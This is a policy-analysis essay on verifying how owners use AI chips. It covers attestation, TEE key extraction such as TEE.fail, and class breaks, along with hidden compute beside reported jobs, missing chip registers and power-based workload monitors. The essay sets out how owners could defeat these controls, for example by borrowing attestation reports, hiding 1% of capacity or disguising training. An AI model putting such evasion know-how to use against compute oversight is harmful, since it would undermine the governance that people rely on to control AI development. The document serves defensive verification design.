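The owner can attack a machine throughout its working life, while an intruder may have only an hour with it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that regular replacement limits this advantage. They assume that AI chips last about three years, or that buyers move to a new generation every two. If the maker fixes known weaknesses in each new generation, attackers must start again.

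The owner decides when to retire its chips. An owner cut off from new chips by export controls has good reason to keep old ones running, and people will have studied the old chips' weaknesses the longest.

Owners also have spare units, so they can destroy some while learning how the chip works. An owner with 10,000 GPUs loses only 0.5% of its stock by destroying 50, but a thief with one stolen GPU has nothing left to attack after destroying it.

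Military designers plan for hostile study of this kind. According to bunnie studios, they design systems assuming that the first unit will go to the Kremlin, though they try hard to prevent it. They track every unit and would rather a device erased its secrets than revealed them. Bank cards go directly to people who may attack them, and their protection only raises the investment an attacker needs. Like military units, AI chips could be tracked by their makers, using serial numbers, but as with bank cards, a hostile buyer can often get samples through an ordinary purchase.

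### Class breaks

An owner who sacrifices 50 of 10,000 chips to find an attack gains most if it also works on the other 9,950. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that compromises an entire class of systems rather than one. One clever person can find the attack and write software to automate it. In AI chips, a class break might come from a flaw in the firmware that checks licences, or from a secret that every chip shares. The maker can fix the firmware if owners install the update, but it can't change read-only code in chips it has already sold, so a flaw there may last as long as the chips do.

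Some attacks need separate work on every chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof* stresses that each unit needs its own keys, so that cracking one device doesn't reveal the secrets in the others. A team may still be able to reuse its method, and will probably work faster on the hundredth chip than on the first, but it has to attack each chip individually.

Petrie proposes several ways to limit what an owner gains from one successful attack. The main design stores only a public key on the chip, so the owner has no secret to extract. Any variant that stores secrets would give each block its own. The authority that issues permissions would use different signing keys for different batches of chips, so a stolen key would unlock only one batch. Petrie would also mix several block designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography, because thousands of identical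 blocks could share one flaw. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that if AI chips across the market vary in design, a break in one design affects only a fraction of them.

An owner would probably look for a class break, a flaw that works against every chip of the same type, before touching the hardware. On bunnie studios, the designer argues that people worry most about someone reading secrets directly out of a chip, but that weak passwords, protocol mistakes and software bugs give attackers far more openings. Part of that argument assumes that attackers rarely get unrestricted physical access, which an owner always has. The rest also applies to owners, since strong hardware does not help when the protocol around it is flawed. AI systems that search code for flaws can make a class break easier to find, but they do much less to reduce the labour of working on 10,000 chips by hand.

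### The cost of cheating on 10,000 chips

As an illustration, suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that cost 30,000 dollars each, and an existing method of disabling their governance mechanism takes 1,000 dollars of labour per chip. Disabling it on every chip would cost 10 million dollars, about 3% of the hardware's 300 million dollar value. The owner gains if the forbidden use is worth more than 1,000 dollars per chip.

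The cost of developing the method can be added:

cost per chip = F / N + c

Here F is the one-off cost of finding the attack, N is the number of chips and c is the cost of the work on each chip. With a class break, c is close to zero. If finding the attack costs 5 million dollars, an owner of 10,000 chips pays 500 dollars per chip, or 1.7% of the chip's price, and an owner of 100,000 chips pays 50 dollars per chip. Without a class break, c remains 1,000 dollars however many chips the owner has. Owners can also share F or buy a finished attack.

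Labour is rarely the only cost. The table adds others to the same example, each with its own assumption.

| Cost | Assumption | Millions of dollars | Share of hardware value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1,000 dollars per chip | 10 | 3.3% |
| Chips sacrificed for study | 50 destroyed | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Chips ruined in treatment | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10% |
| Time out of service | 3 months of a 3-year life | 25 | 8% |
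| Risk of confiscation | 20% chance of losing every chip | 60 | 20% |

Together these come to about 42% of the hardware's value, ignoring small overlaps. Almost half of that is the risk of confiscation, which matters only to an owner who can be caught and punished. For an owner who doesn't fear discovery, the total falls to about 22%.

The designer can raise the labour cost of tampering and the number of chips it ruins. Petrie puts the security logic beside the circuits it controls, so that a careless alteration damages the chip, and estimates that an owner would have to disable most of the security blocks. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, that means more than 5,000 alterations. If each cost 6 dollars, altering a chip would cost as much as buying it. This calculation applies only to attacks on individual blocks, because an owner who obtained the key that signs the permissions would not need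 to alter any.

### Firms, criminal networks and states

Published rankings of owners by resources mostly describe what each owner could afford under these two kinds of cost. Commercial firms, Ansari's lowest tier, might look for flaws in software and licence checks, and might also arrange their work so that monitoring software misclassifies it. Ansari thinks existing techniques, including signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, can in principle deal with such firms.

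The middle tier, well-funded groups outside government, would include a rich criminal network working from a country that leaves it alone. These groups can use power measurement and fault injection. Ansari therefore doubts that Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors per block is enough, because experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that protection against such attacks takes extra area, power and design effort. The extra area alone seems a weak objection, since Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and blocks four times as large would still take up only about 2%. The extra power and design work are harder to estimate.

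Petrie's threat model assumes a stronger non-state adversary. The main adversary is a secret project with considerable hardware expertise and about a billion dollars, enough to buy the chips in the example three times over. A more ambitious version adds a state that attacks openly, may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. In both cases Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an owner who unlocked a few dozen would not have defeated the design.

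Ansari thinks even a state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one by one, but that depends on how slow the work is. If each chip needed a day on a laboratory instrument, 10,000 chips would take 27 years on one instrument, or a year on 27. A state might accept that for an important project, but a firm would not. If the work cost $1,000 per chip and needed no rare equipment, a large firm could pay for it too.

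A class break can also put an attack within reach of a lower tier of attacker. Even if only a state laboratory could find a flaw, exploiting it may not require a laboratory, and once somebody leaks or sells it, a firm can use it on every chip it owns. A verifier that expects to face only commercial firms still has to consider who might supply them with attacks. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security features of today's AI chips. The prize could also replace some of the guesses about the cost of attacks with measurements.

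## Signature checks, keys and encrypted memory in the owner's hands

A server contains several protections that depend on different things. A firmware signature check uses a public key and needs no secret. Attestation needs a private key, which stays in the owner's building as long as the chip does. Memory encryption protects data moving to and from the memory chips, and its strength depends on whether anyone can watch that traffic for long.

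### Firmware checks and public keys

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU. NVIDIA keeps the signing key, so an owner who held an H100 for years and read out every bit stored on it still could not forge a firmware signature.

Anyone may read the public key, but an owner who could replace it could make the chip accept their own firmware. The chip therefore has to compare the key with a reference that nobody can rewrite, normally stored in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny elements that the factory sets permanently.

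Some firmware checks do need a secret. NVIDIA authenticated firmware with AES on the V100, an earlier data-centre GPU, according to Nertney. AES is symmetric, meaning the same key both creates and checks an authentication code, so a chip that checks firmware this way has to hold a key that could also approve a forgery. If many chips share that key, extracting it from one exposes them all. Signatures avoid this risk, which is why Petrie's main off-switch design keeps only a public key on the chip.

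An owner can still attack a signature check by disturbing the circuit until it skips the check, or by finding a mistake in it. In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when validating signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a CPU. According to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, the flaw allowed malicious microcode to load on machines running SEV-SNP. The attack did not require stealing AMD's signing key, because a weak hash function undermines the check however well the maker guards the key. The result is a class break, which affects every processor that shares the flaw.

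Before relying on a chip, a verifier can guard against mistakes of this kind by insisting that the maker publish the checking code and by paying people to attack it. Neither step gives an owner anything useful to steal. The verifier has less control over attempts to disturb the circuit, which happen on the owner's premises.

Even with a perfect check, a distant verifier still needs a signed report, and signing a report requires a private key on the chip.

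### Private keys in the owner's building

According to Nertney, NVIDIA fuses a private key into each H100 during manufacture and destroys every other copy, so the only remaining copy is in the owner's machine room. Bellemare warns that attackers can read the contents of fuses and other permanent memory by imaging them. He prefers a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives the key from its own manufacturing differences, because probing the circuit should destroy those differences. He also calls for more research into the limits of this method. He notes that some smartphone TEEs are designed to resist attacks that measure power use or induce faults, but researchers have still attacked them successfully.

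*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel keeps its own copy of the provisioning root key that is stored in each processor's fuses. Intel derives from that copy the key that the processor will use to certify its attestation keys, and issues a certificate for it. An ordinary owner cannot reach Intel's copy, but a state with leverage over the company might, and could then forge reports without touching a machine. NVIDIA's practice prevents this if the factory destroys its copies, which a verifier has to take on trust.

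Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from a stolen key only if the verifier keeps a list of chips and expects each to report under its own key. An owner then has to extract a key for every chip it wants to misuse. If the verifier checks only that a report comes from some genuine chip, one stolen key can sign for any number of machines.

Makers can revoke a compromised chip's certificate only after they learn of the compromise. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that revocation begins with a report to the vendor and may then take time. A cloud company has every reason to report a stolen key, but an owner who extracted the key from its own chip has none, so the chip's certificate stays valid.

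Firmware flaws can also expose a stored key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to recover the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD keeps that secret in a separate security processor, but the researchers reached it through weaknesses in how that processor handled firmware and guarded its fuses. An owner who controls the host's software could look for such a flaw without opening the case.

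### Why servers encrypt memory less strongly than PCs did

A CPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and the wires to them cross the motherboard, where an owner can reach them. Encryption hides the data on those wires. For full protection, the processor must also detect altered data (integrity) and old data put back in place of new data (freshness).

Intel's original SGX, for PCs, provided all three. Each time the processor wrote a line of protected memory, it advanced that line's counter and used the counter in the encryption, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. It also stored a code computed from the data and the counter. If somebody restored an old line, the code no longer matched, because the counter had advanced. A processor has no room for millions of counters, so SGX kept most of them in the same exposed memory and protected them with further counters,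 forming a tree with only the top level on the chip.

The tree grows with the memory it protects. According to Johnson and colleagues, who work at Intel, each extra level lets the same storage on the chip cover eight times as much memory. *SecScale* (2024), a research proposal for server processors, puts the practical limit of the original scheme at about 256 MB. A terabyte is 4,096 times as much, so the extra levels needed are:

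log₈(1 TB / 256 MB) = log₈(4,096) = 4

The processor might then have to fetch four more counters to verify the data from one memory read. Intel found that these extra fetches slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory, and the counters also took up memory that the server's owner had paid for.

The encrypted link between CPU and GPU doesn't have this problem because its messages arrive in order, so each end needs only a running count for each key. But programs read memory in any order, so the processor would need a separate count for every line of memory.

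Intel dropped the tree for its server processors. It kept the encryption, which adds only a small delay, and uses access controls to stop other software on the machine from reading or altering protected data. The encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data, so the same data written to the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel (2026) explains that this protects secrecy only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who takes memory from a machine that has lost power. Someone who can watch the ciphertext change over time can learn from the repetitions. NVIDIA judged the same repetition "unacceptable" on the GPU link and designed the link to avoid it.

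The table combines Intel's 2021 and 2026 ratings of the protection each design offers against someone with physical access to the memory. Intel rates all three as effective against software attacks.

| Physical attack | Original SGX on PCs | Server encryption | Server encryption with integrity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
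| Restoring old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In 2021, Intel's table listed "Yes" for the server design's secrecy against hardware attacks, with an exception in a note. Intel's newer paper, first issued in November 2025, lists "Partial".

The integrity codes in the last column are an option on some newer processors. Each line of memory gets a 28- or 29-bit code, which Intel stores in space otherwise used for error correction. This adds no memory traffic but leaves the machine less able to recover from memory faults. The code catches altered data but not old data that has been put back in memory along with its old code, which is still valid.

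These choices make sense in a guarded building, but not when the owner wants to watch the wires. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud companies that "want to host other parties' workloads, but do not want access to those workloads". Such a company already keeps strangers away from its motherboards. The full tree would constantly slow its customers' work to stop an attack that a locked door also stops, and simple encryption still protects discarded or stolen memory.

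Freshness, the assurance that memory holds current data rather than an old copy, matters more to a verifier than to most tenants, who mainly want secrecy. If a scheme keeps a running count of a machine's operations in ordinary server memory, an owner who could restore yesterday's contents would also restore yesterday's count, even if encryption kept the number secret.

Engineers may yet find a way to provide freshness with less overhead. *SecScale* proposes letting the processor use data before it has finished checking them, and replacing one tall tree of counters with many smaller trees of codes. According to the paper, no other known proposal from the previous three years protected large memories against restored data with only a modest slowdown. The design does not protect processors already in service, however, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware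 fix.

### Memory inside the GPU's package

AI accelerators keep their fastest memory out of easy reach. The H100 puts the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, so the wires between them don't cross the circuit board. NVIDIA engineers describe in ACM Queue a protected region of this memory where the GPU processes data at full speed. The data there is unencrypted, and NVIDIA relies on access controls and the package to protect it.

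NVIDIA does encrypt memory outside the package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses external video memory, and NVIDIA states in its release notes that the chip encrypts traffic to that memory in confidential mode.

The CPU beside the GPU still uses ordinary memory, usually DDR modules that plug into the motherboard. In 2023, one of NVIDIA's goals for the H100 was to prevent interposers, devices placed on the PCIe link or on DDR memory to record traffic, from leaking data or code. Nertney leaves the protection of DDR memory to the CPU makers and lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Intel had published the limits of its server memory encryption two years earlier. NVIDIA's goal for DDR memory therefore depended on another company's product and went beyond what that company promised.

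A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, the type of memory its CPUs use, according to NVIDIA. Even in this newer system, then, about 72% of the fast memory is still outside the GPU packages. NVIDIA's rack-wide guarantee therefore covers two kinds of memory that an owner would have to attack in quite different ways.

Packaging helps a verifier most when the mechanism the verifier relies on runs entirely inside the package. If a licence check keeps its state on the GPU, an owner cannot observe it directly by recording traffic on the server's memory modules. The owner would have to attack the package itself, which takes more skill and ruins more chips.

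### What TEE.fail recovered

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC published *TEE.fail*, an attack on server memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They spent less than 1,000 dollars, bought parts second-hand, and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same. An earlier study had put the equipment at about 170,000 dollars, and companies that ran TEEs on strangers' machines had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could manage such an attack. TEE.fail needs physical access to a running server and control of its operating system, both of which an owner has.

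The attack exposed different keys on Intel and AMD machines. On fully updated Intel machines in trusted status, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies attestation keys. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as claiming to have recovered attestation keys only "in some cases". That qualification matters because Intel and AMD store these keys differently. Sakurai explains that Intel's TEEs hold them in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

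"Fully updated" describes a machine's firmware and settings. A report can confirm that the owner has installed every patch, but it has no field showing whether somebody has attached equipment to the memory.

With Intel's key, the researchers could sign a report for software that ran without protection. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, could read its secrets and profit without detection. NVIDIA's GPU reports do not identify the machine the GPU is in, so the researchers borrowed one from another computer and passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running AI work outside any TEE. At Secret Network, another blockchain, all participating nodes shared one master key, so one node was enough to expose the whole network's confidential data.

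TEE.fail did not recover the private key in an NVIDIA GPU, so a report that the GPU signs about its own firmware is still evidence about that firmware. But the attack does defeat the CPU's report about the software running beside the GPU. On an affected Intel server, an owner could send a valid-looking report for one of the self-logging programs that Gloria Z favours and run something else.

The cost would deter few large owners. An owner of 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 1,250 servers. Johnson and colleagues describe how the processors in one Intel server share one attestation identity, so if a verifier listed every server, the owner would have to extract up to 1,250 keys. The same 1,000 dollars of equipment would then cost less than a dollar per server. Labour and downtime, which the researchers' figure excludes, would cost more than the equipment.

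### Replies from Intel, AMD and their critics

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) confirms that the attack extends to processors with DDR5 memory, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 chips. Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

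Intel had set out that position a few weeks earlier, after researchers disclosed two related attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because it had never promised protection against attackers with physical access. It suggested the integrity codes as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory, but the codes do little against an attacker who only observes it.

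Software can protect small secrets somewhat better. In a 2026 paper, Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data and changing them at every write, so that repeated data no longer looks the same on the wires. This uses extra memory, so it suits a signing key better than the weights of a large model. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode updates cannot change the encryption engine. Processors already sold will therefore keep the weakness.

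Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the vendors' defence. The attacks do need physical access, he writes, but "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In his account, a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, and the company running it always has physical access. The vendors can reply that their technical papers have excluded such attacks for years, and Intel's 2021 paper does exclude them. The exclusions show that Intel and AMD did not promise this protection, but that does not help a verifier who needs it, and no vendor currently promises it for a commercial server TEE. One reader of his post noted that protecting a whole system from physical attack would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in banks' key-storage devices, such as enclosures that erase their secrets.

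After the earlier attacks, Intel advised that parties relying on a platform "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". This is sound advice for a tenant and fairly easy to follow. A hospital, for example, can choose a large cloud company with guarded buildings and little motive to spy on its patients. A verifier who distrusts the owner doesn't have that choice, because the building it wants to check belongs to the owner.

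### Vouching for the building

Most of the remedies proposed since TEE.fail try to show a remote party that a machine is in a guarded data centre. They rely on the identifier that the maker assigns to each processor, which appears in the attestation report or its accompanying certificates. Someone then vouches that the processor with that identifier belongs to them or is in a particular place.

| Scheme | Who vouches | How a remote party checks |
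|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | AMD, for registered cloud companies | The report carries a signature from a key that AMD ties to that company |
| Google's host registry | Google | A public look-up of the processor's identifier |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner's signed certificate names the processor in the report |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The same, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors |
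| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | A shared, signed register of processors and their locations |

Flashbots, a blockchain research company, says that checking Google's registry takes a single web request. Sakurai found that the checks in TEE Anchor add about 5 milliseconds to verifying a report on Intel machines. The scheme in *Proof of Cloud* takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to obtain its second signed report.

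TEE Anchor defends against stolen keys, but not when the company that endorses the servers extracts the key itself. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can forge any report, but the forgery fails because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which no cloud company has endorsed. If the endorsing company extracts a key from one of its own servers, the identifier is on its list, the endorsement is genuine, and the forged report passes every check. Sakurai explicitly excludes this case by assuming that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, but it is the case that matters most in governance.

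The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain companies, comes closer to what a verifier needs because its members do not rely only on the owner's word. According to Sakurai, registration can include in-person witnessing by members and tags that show tampering. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that participants in the first ceremony attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, with a sixth to follow. A data centre with 1,250 servers would need far more witnessing and tagging. Once the witnesses leave, the hosting company again has sole custody, so the register records where a machine was and who was looking after it, but not what happened to it afterwards.

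Vouching also moves trust to whoever operates the checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, criticizes cloud attestation for replacing direct evidence from hardware with trust in opaque services run by the largest cloud companies. This is acceptable to many tenants because they already trust the company. But a regulator relying on these services would be asking the companies it supervises to certify themselves.

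The verifier, such as a treaty body, could instead issue certificates itself, but only for chips in buildings that its own staff or a trusted third party control. A scheme like TEE Anchor would let it do so without the chip makers' cooperation. It could not safely vouch for chips in a building that it only visits, for the same reason that the Alliance's register goes out of date. If a state seized the building, or chips went missing, the treaty body could revoke the certificates as soon as it found out, and tenants would stop sending data to those machines, but the chips would still work for whoever held them.

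## What an attestation report leaves open when the host is dishonest

If every signing key is safe, each report the verifier receives comes from a genuine chip. That settles almost everything for a tenant, who asks only about its own job. A regulator wants to know what all of an owner's chips have been doing, and valid reports can leave that open. The owner may have taken the reports from machines other than the ones doing the work, may run other jobs beside the reported ones, or may have chips that never report. The verifier must also trust that the company that certified the keys has not certified false ones.

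### Tying a GPU to one machine

According to Gu and colleagues, an H100's signed report contains measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. Anyone who checks the report learns that a genuine GPU in the expected state answered the request. The report doesn't identify the server that holds the GPU or the job it is running, so an owner could present a report from one GPU in the expected state on behalf of another. TEE.fail demonstrates this with a GPU report borrowed from a different computer.

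The CPU can narrow the gap if its own key is safe. A GPU in confidential mode must be paired with a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and *C8s* (2026), a design for managing large numbers of confidential virtual machines, anchors the combined report in the CPU. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, and that software can check the attached GPUs. Gloria Z writes that at Tinfoil, which runs private AI services, the first program to run in the virtual machine fetches the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs.

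Binding a GPU completely to one machine would require the CPU and GPU to sign evidence about each other. When they agree on keys for their encrypted link, each could include a value from that exchange in its signed report. Intel's report already has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. A verifier who found the same value under both signatures would know that the two chips were at either end of the same link. The verifier would also need a list that pairs each CPU with its GPUs, and a fresh check whenever someone changes the hardware.

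Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for the results of joint checks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes a field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a verifier would have to insist on it.

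The draft also makes two assumptions that suit a cloud customer better than a regulator. The first is that the set of GPUs stays the same after set-up. The result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected, and Kostal and colleagues write that the platform must block later additions, but the owner runs the platform. The second is that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other, for example over NVLink. Large training runs depend on such sharing, so the draft doesn't cover the jobs that would interest a regulator most.

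Binding the chips together still doesn't show what they did after start-up. Gloria Z warns that a program can be present in the measured software without ever running, and that settings outside the measurement can change how a program behaves. The security company Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of gap as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If a treaty relied on a logging program, the measurement would have to include every setting that could turn the logging off.

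### Other work beside the reported job

Even if the verifier has approved everything in a virtual machine, the owner's hypervisor can start a second one on the same server, with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved machine cannot detect the other. This requires no attack, because cloud companies routinely divide servers between customers. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. On an eight-GPU server, seven GPUs could send valid reports while the owner used the eighth for something else.

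A tenant's report leaves out the hypervisor on purpose, but a verifier would want one that covers the hypervisor and everything it has launched.

Gloria Z calculates how much an owner could do with a small hidden share of a data centre. The example has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an owner who hides 1% of their capacity. The target is 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The time needed is

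t = T / (N × r × f)

where T is the target, N the number of GPUs, r the rate of each and f the hidden share. The hidden capacity is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the owner reaches the target in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and describes the calculation as very rough. The table extends it to other cases.

| Hidden share | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
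|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 1% | 116 days | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 116 days |

To keep hidden work below 10²⁴ operations over a year, a verifier would have to account for about 99.7% of the smaller site's capacity and 99.97% of the larger one's. The owner need not set aside particular chips for hidden work, because using every GPU for 14 minutes a day provides about 1% of a site's capacity.

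These figures assume that the GPUs run at full speed. At an illustrative 40% of that speed, the 116 days become 290. The choice of threshold affects the time more. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an owner would need more than three years to reach that with 1% of 10,000 GPUs.

### Chips that never report

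Suppose a verifier receives 9,900 valid reports from a company. The reports are complete if the company has 9,900 chips, but if it has 10,000, they leave out the 1% in Gloria Z's example. The verifier can tell which is true only with a register of all existing chips and who holds them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out a framework in which a verifier must establish both that known data centres have accounted for their use and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered across many places. Attestation can help with the first task, but a hidden data centre would send no reports.

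Chip makers could compile most of a register from their serial numbers, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Ansari warns that production is becoming less concentrated, and that the mechanisms a treaty would need most may take years to develop and about four more to spread. A register that starts today omits chips that owners already hold unless they declare them, and a state with its own chip industry could leave some of its production off the list. Owners will report some chips as broken or scrapped, so the verifier needs evidence of their destruction. The verifier also needs separate evidence of where each chip is, because a register shows only that it exists.

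How complete the register must be depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. In Gloria Z's example, 100 GPUs reach MIRI's threshold in less than four months, so a regime built for thousands of chips could miss them.

### Why a tenant can manage without this

A hospital that rents eight GPUs to analyse scans has no reason to care whether the cloud company runs other work on the same server or owns another 100 chips that never report. It does need its scans processed on the GPUs it checked, but it can largely leave that to the cloud company. Rezabek (2026) points out that in a conventional cloud, the party running the machine and the party housing it are usually the same company or are bound by enforceable contracts. The boundary between the host and the virtual machine is then internal rather than hostile.

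A tenant needs to check only one job, and one valid report can be enough for that. A regulator enforcing a ban on certain training runs has to establish that no chip anywhere is being used for one. Additional valid reports help only if the regulator knows how many chips exist and how much of each chip's capacity the reports cover.

The tenant has also chosen a chip maker to trust. If the hospital doubts NVIDIA, it can use another supplier or keep its scans in its own building. But a treaty body has to check whatever chips its members own, including those whose makers some members distrust.

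### Who vouches for the keys

A chip maker that can certify a device key can also certify a key that belongs to no device. Whoever held such a key could sign a report about software that never ran, on a chip that doesn't exist. The report would pass every check because its signature and the certificates above it would be valid. Gloria Z calls key provenance, meaning who created the keys and who can certify them, the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

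Forged reports from the chipmaker are a modest worry for a domestic regulator, since a company like NVIDIA would risk its business by producing them for a customer. They become a serious worry in a treaty between the United States and China, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American and China would be relying on them to vouch for the conduct of American data centres. The United States would have the same worry about reports from chips made in China.

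Bellemare treats the manufacturer and its suppliers as adversaries for this reason. He prefers that each chip derive its key from a physical unclonable function, so that the maker would have no copy of the private key to leak or hand over. But somebody still has to certify which public keys belong to real chips, and that party could also certify a key it made itself.

It would help to involve more keys, as Gloria Z suggests, so that no single party can certify a chip alone. For example, officials from two rival states could watch the factory read out each chip's public key and both sign its entry in the register. Anyone using a forged key would then need both states to have approved a false entry.

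### Open designs and their limits

Shared certification doesn't show a state what the chip does with its key. The usual answer is to publish the design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit between the chip and the outside world and inspect all data passing between them. It could confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed below a limit on operations without revealing the exact number. They argue that rival states would trust such a device only if its design were fully open source and auditable, and if every party could monitor the supply chain to its own satisfaction.

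Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, quoted by Bellemare, that a system should stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands. Open security chips already exist. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open silicon until learning of projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some of this work has reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. An open design lets each state's engineers look for deliberate weaknesses and ordinary mistakes before they depend on the chip.

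Even if a chip's design is perfect, the factory may not have built the chip to match it. Bellemare notes that a single malicious employee can compromise a component that goes into many products. Checking for such tampering means comparing the finished chip with the published design, for example under a microscope. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available techniques for verifying chip manufacturing and concludes that none provides enough protection alone. An attacker might hide a flaw in a circuit block bought from another company, alter the chemical treatment of individual transistors, or substitute a different piece of silicon during packaging. Nobody can patch flaws like these after delivery. The paper recommends combining techniques, examining the most critical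 chips most closely, and having neutral bodies do the checking.

The guarantee processor reduces the problem by making only a small part of the system open, so NVIDIA could keep its GPU design secret. Ansari notes that a single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but creates a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has published an answer on how much the guarantee processor would slow the GPU. Existing chips would also need to be modified or replaced.

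### Random challenges and recomputation

Other proposals use evidence from outside the chip's own report. In one, a verifier sends challenges at random times. If an owner claims that a GPU is serving a particular model, the verifier can ask for a quick calculation that uses the model's weights. The GPU can answer in time only if the weights are already in its fast memory, because fetching them takes too long. Gloria Z suggests this to catch both swapped models and unreported work. The challenges make cheating harder because a GPU full of one model's weights has less room for another, but they show only what was in memory when they arrived.

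Recomputation tests whether a declared job happened as described. The verifier picks some jobs at random, and a trusted set of machines reruns them with the same inputs. If the outputs match, the owner described those jobs accurately. The verifier can then add up the declared work and compare it with the most the chips could have done, which is called compute accounting.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why the sum is hard to get right. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an honest owner would then appear to have hidden 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's threshold. A dishonest owner could exploit the same uncertainty by claiming repeated calculations that never took place.

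Checking results by recomputation also doesn't identify the chip that did the work, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. An owner with undeclared chips could run the declared jobs on those, leaving the declared chips free. Recomputation can therefore show what a particular data centre did only with both binding and a register.

### Measuring the power supply

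A GPU draws current whenever it does arithmetic, and a verifier can measure that current from outside the chip. Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classifiers against operators who disguise their work, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two such tests from the same year. Both classifiers learned from labelled examples and identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy. Detection of one disguised form of light fine-tuning fell to 43% in one study and 48% to 88% in the other, although a second test in that other study restored it to at least 98%.

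Kimpson tried a different method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. He clamped a current sensor to the auxiliary power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A model learned only the permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything unfamiliar. It detected at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it also detected all 188 episodes in which he alternated training with permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

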